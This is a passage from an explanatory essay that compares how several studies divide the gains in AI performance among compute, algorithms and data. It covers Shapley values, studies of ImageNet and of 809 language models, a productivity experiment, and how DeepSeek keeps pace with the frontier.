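People often ask instead how much the developer would lose without one of the inputs. Without the new compute, the score would be 15, a loss of 45 points, or 90% of the gain. Without the new algorithm, it would be 30, a loss of 60% of the gain. These percentages add up to 150%, so a chip maker and an algorithm researcher can both truthfully claim most of the credit.

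### Averaging over every order

Several studies use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves together. It averages each input's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, compute gets

(20 + 45) / 2 = 32.5 points

and the algorithm gets 17.5, so their shares are 65% and 35%. Each input receives what it adds alone plus half of the 25 shared points. With compute, data and algorithms, there are six orders to average.

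The shares always add up to the whole gain, but splitting the shared points equally is a convention. A company can't use the split to decide whether to spend its next dollar on chips or on researchers. The shares also depend on the scale used to measure the gain. In the example, the score rises sixfold, and compute multiplies it by 3 or 4, depending on the order. If the gain is measured in logarithms instead of points, compute's average share is 69%.

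The calculation requires all four scores, and in some fields researchers can measure them. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Modern solvers on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. For linear programming, a method for planning problems such as delivery schedules, in about two decades hardware became 20 times faster and algorithms 9 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore supplied 42% of the combined 180-fold improvement.

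Nobody will train a 2012 model design with 10^26 FLOP to fill in the missing score for AI, so researchers fit a formula to existing models and use it to predict how the untested combinations would have performed.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to about a hundred programs that classify photographs from a collection called ImageNet. They described a program's accuracy as

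accuracy = σ(compute term) × σ(data term)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula behind the ECI. The compute term grows with the logarithm of the training compute and with the calendar year. The data term grows with the logarithm of the number of training images and also with the year. For AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the baseline, the formula gives 0.71 × 0.86, or 61% accuracy. Ten times as much compute raises the first factor to 0.78 and the accuracy to 66%. A shortage of either input limits what the other can achieve, so the researchers needed Shapley values to divide the credit.

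| Comparison | Better algorithms | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Epoch AI summarizes the study as crediting about 45% to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. A plain average of all eleven comparisons in the paper gives 43%, 41% and 17%. More importantly, the shares vary widely, with algorithms mattering most in the early years and compute and data gaining importance later. Repeating the calculation on a log-odds scale hardly changed the results.

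The "algorithms" share is the effect of the calendar year, so it includes anything that improved over time apart from the number of operations and images, such as cleaner labels. The data share is also uncertain. The researchers had so few programs to compare that they had to assume in advance that extreme effects were unlikely. Without that assumption, some of their fits gave unrealistic values for data.

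These results are mainly of historical interest. AlexNet's training took about 5 × 10^17 operations, which one H100 could perform in 20 minutes at 40% of its peak speed.

### 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-like test MMLU, and corrected them for lucky guesses. Their formula is

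ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + company + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all companies share, and the company effect captures each company's lasting advantage. The remainder is whatever distinguishes one model from others by the same company.

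Dividing an effect by 0.79 turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect rose by 0.69 between the first and last parts of the sample, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of

10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

or roughly 3.5× a year. The company effects were also large. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in the first part of their sample with the best in the last part. For models below the frontier, they included only major developers and compared the first model to reach a score of 15% with the smallest later model to do so. The figures are changes in log-odds.

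| Source of the change | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among the best models, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The paper's main finding is that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance. This refers to the share of each model's score that compute explains, which is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. Compute explains more than 100% of the gain between those two models, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict.

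Among the small models, the score stayed almost the same while compute fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

Compute explains only 32% of the differences in score among all 809 models. Release period and company together explain about 21%, and none of these factors explains the other 47%. This lower share for compute covers the whole set, and most of those models are nowhere near the frontier. Many are versions of another model adapted for a particular job, which changes the score but hardly changes the compute.

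### How firm the frontier result is

The 5,000× depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, because OpenAI has not published the figure. The website LifeArchitect estimates it at 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much as Grok 4, compute would have contributed 2.2 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which would still be most of the gain.

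Starting from Llama 2 also exaggerates the growth, because OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 four months earlier. Frontier compute has been growing about 5× a year, a rate that gives only about 13× over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

Compute may also matter less for large models than it does on average. Mertens and colleagues found that among the 61 larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase adds 1.7, about two thirds of the total gain. The period effect in this group is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 50 instead of 7.5. Both estimates are uncertain with so few models, but if they are right, shared progress plays a much larger role at the frontier.

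To check their results, Mertens and colleagues removed the models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and they again found that compute was the main source of the gain, contributing 1.5. But their figures for the total gain are inconsistent. The four parts of the breakdown sum to 1.2, while the paper gives a total of 2.5 and the two models' scores imply 1.8.

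The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also looks far too high. The paper gives 10^25.8, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but training took 2.8 million chip-hours. Even at the H100's full 16-bit speed, that allows only

2.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

and at most about twice as much with 8-bit numbers. The likely explanation is that the researchers multiplied the training tokens by all 671 billion parameters, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times Llama 2's compute. At 0.79 per tenfold increase, compute would then contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8, or a little over a quarter.

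Compute is probably still the largest source of GPT-4.5's advantage over Llama 2. The check with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't support extending that conclusion to every leading model, and may even be evidence against doing so.

The 50-fold saving for small models also has an accounting problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then using distillation. The 10^21.4 FLOP given in the paper would train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure seems to leave out the compute used to train the original model. This omission is common with distilled models.

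### Time saved at work

Benchmarks only indirectly measure how useful a model is. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how quickly people work with different models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did a professional task, such as revising a financial report or analyzing the results of a statistical test. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI, and paid a bonus for good work. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average.

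Each additional year in a model's release date went with a reduction of about 8% in working time. A tenfold increase in training compute went with a reduction of about 6%. Compute grew about 6× a year among these models, so Merali calculated its yearly contribution as

log10(6.2) × 0.061 ≈ 0.048

and subtracted this from the total yearly gain of 0.083. The remaining 0.035 was labeled algorithmic progress. The paper gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithms in one place and 58% and 42% in another. The numbers in the calculation support the second version.

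Merali compares the remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't attribute to more workers or more equipment. Such a residual contains everything the researcher didn't measure, which here includes better training data and people's growing skill in using AI, as well as new algorithms.

The estimate for compute is too imprecise to support any particular split. Its standard error is 0.059, almost as large as the estimate. Even if the yearly total were exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for compute's share would run from about −50% to 170%.

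The two estimates in the subtraction are also based on different groups of people. The estimate for release date includes people who worked without AI, whom Merali treated as if they had a model from November 2022, so some of the yearly gain may come from having any AI at all. The estimate for compute includes only AI users. It also doesn't control for release date, so it may include gains from better methods that arrived in the same models. These problems could push the shares in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

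The result would differ again for quality. On tasks that didn't need outside tools, expert graders scored the models' own answers about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, for each tenfold increase in compute. People who used the models scored about 4.3 regardless of the model's compute. With the strongest models, people's edits seem to have made the answers worse. A study would therefore find that compute clearly improves quality if it graded the models' own answers, but find no effect if it graded people's finished work.

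### What the shares leave out

None of these calculations isolates algorithms from data. In studies of language models, the compute share includes the volume of data. But Ho and colleagues separated model size from data for some pairs of models, and attributed 57% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3 to more parameters and 36% to more data.

Studies usually credit the gains from better data to something else. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of a company's "secret sauce". Microsoft's large advantage probably owes a lot to its Phi models, which Epoch AI mentions as a good example of what synthetic data can do. Shared progress also includes gains from better data. If the 7.5× gain divided in the same proportion as the separate gains in Patel and Han's small experiment, better data would account for about 3.8× and better model recipes for 2×.

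Studies that count only pretraining compute can also give methods too much credit. Suppose two models each use 10^26 FLOP in pretraining, and the second uses another 10^26 for reinforcement learning. Such a study would treat their compute as equal and attribute the second model's whole advantage to better methods. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public information on post-training compute to estimate a trend. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3× a year, but didn't explain the estimate.

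Mertens and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding ten reasoning models, including o1. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the main factor. Their sample ends in March 2025, so it covers only the first months of reasoning models and none of the fall in pretraining loss in 2026.

The starting date matters for a similar reason. By 2022, practically every major developer used Transformers, so a study that starts then can only measure what extra compute achieved with Transformers already in place, and gives the Transformer itself no credit. In the invented example, this means starting with the new algorithm, where more compute adds 45 points instead of 20. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found in small models, some of the progress since 2022 that seems to come from compute is a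 delayed benefit of the Transformer, which was invented in 2017.

Mertens and colleagues looked for a change of this kind within their sample. The effect of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would help settle the question.

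Company effects partly address Whitfill's objection that some laboratories have better methods than others. But each effect is constant over the whole sample, so if a company improved faster than its rivals, the difference ends up in the remainder.

### DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's preview and apparently took less compute to train. R1 may be weaker evidence against a large role for compute than it looks. Epoch AI finds the result less surprising because the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and distillation may have helped as well.

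DeepSeek has stayed fairly close to the leaders since. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own estimate, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), was three to six months.

A developer can stay eight months behind with much less compute than the leader. Suppose the largest training runs grow 5× a year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Over eight months, these changes multiply to

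5^(8/12) × 10^(8/12) ≈ 2.9 × 4.6 ≈ 14

The follower can therefore match the leader's model from eight months ago with about a fourteenth of the compute in the leader's current run. If the compute needed to match a given model falls only 3× a year, the follower needs about a sixth. At the catch-up rates of 16× to 60× a year that MIRI estimated, it needs between a nineteenth and a forty-fifth. A follower can therefore stay close even if the frontier depends heavily on compute.

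To overtake the leader with a fourteenth of its compute, DeepSeek would need methods 14 times as efficient as the leader's current ones. It would also have to keep them secret, or the leader could use them on far more chips. Copying the leader's methods or training on its model's answers helps a developer catch up, but getting ahead requires new methods, better data or more compute.

DeepSeek has sometimes matched leading models on particular tests. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's September model scored 74.2% on the coding benchmark Deep-SWE, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous Flash model had scored 54.4%. But a lead of 0.2 points on one test is weak evidence of overall ability, and by mid-September GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the ECI.

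The distinction between leading and catching up also explains why the same progress can look small in one comparison and large in another. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds for both the best models and the small ones. For the best models, compute added much more, at 2.9. For the small models, shared progress made up almost half of the improvement that let developers use 50 times less compute.

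The choice of target similarly affects the shares. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that early methods might need an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard target, so algorithms get nearly all the credit.

The studies' shares are therefore answers to different questions, and averaging them would be meaningless.

| Study | Period | Measure | What counts as data | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Number of images | Compute about 45%, algorithms 45%, data 10% |
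| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Perplexity on standard texts | Number of tokens, included in scaling; quality falls under algorithms | Scaling 60–95%, algorithms 5–40% |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Benchmark scores of small models | Choice of training corpus | Data 52–92%, model recipes 8–48%; excludes growth in compute |
| Mertens and colleagues, best models | 2022–2025 | Level of the MMLU-Pro score | Volume falls under compute, quality under the other effects | Compute 77–88% |
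| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 2022–2025 | Differences in MMLU-Pro scores | As above | Compute 32%, period and company 21%, remainder 47% |
| Merali | 2022–2025 | Time to finish professional tasks | Volume falls under compute, quality under the remainder | Compute 56–58%, everything else 42–44% |
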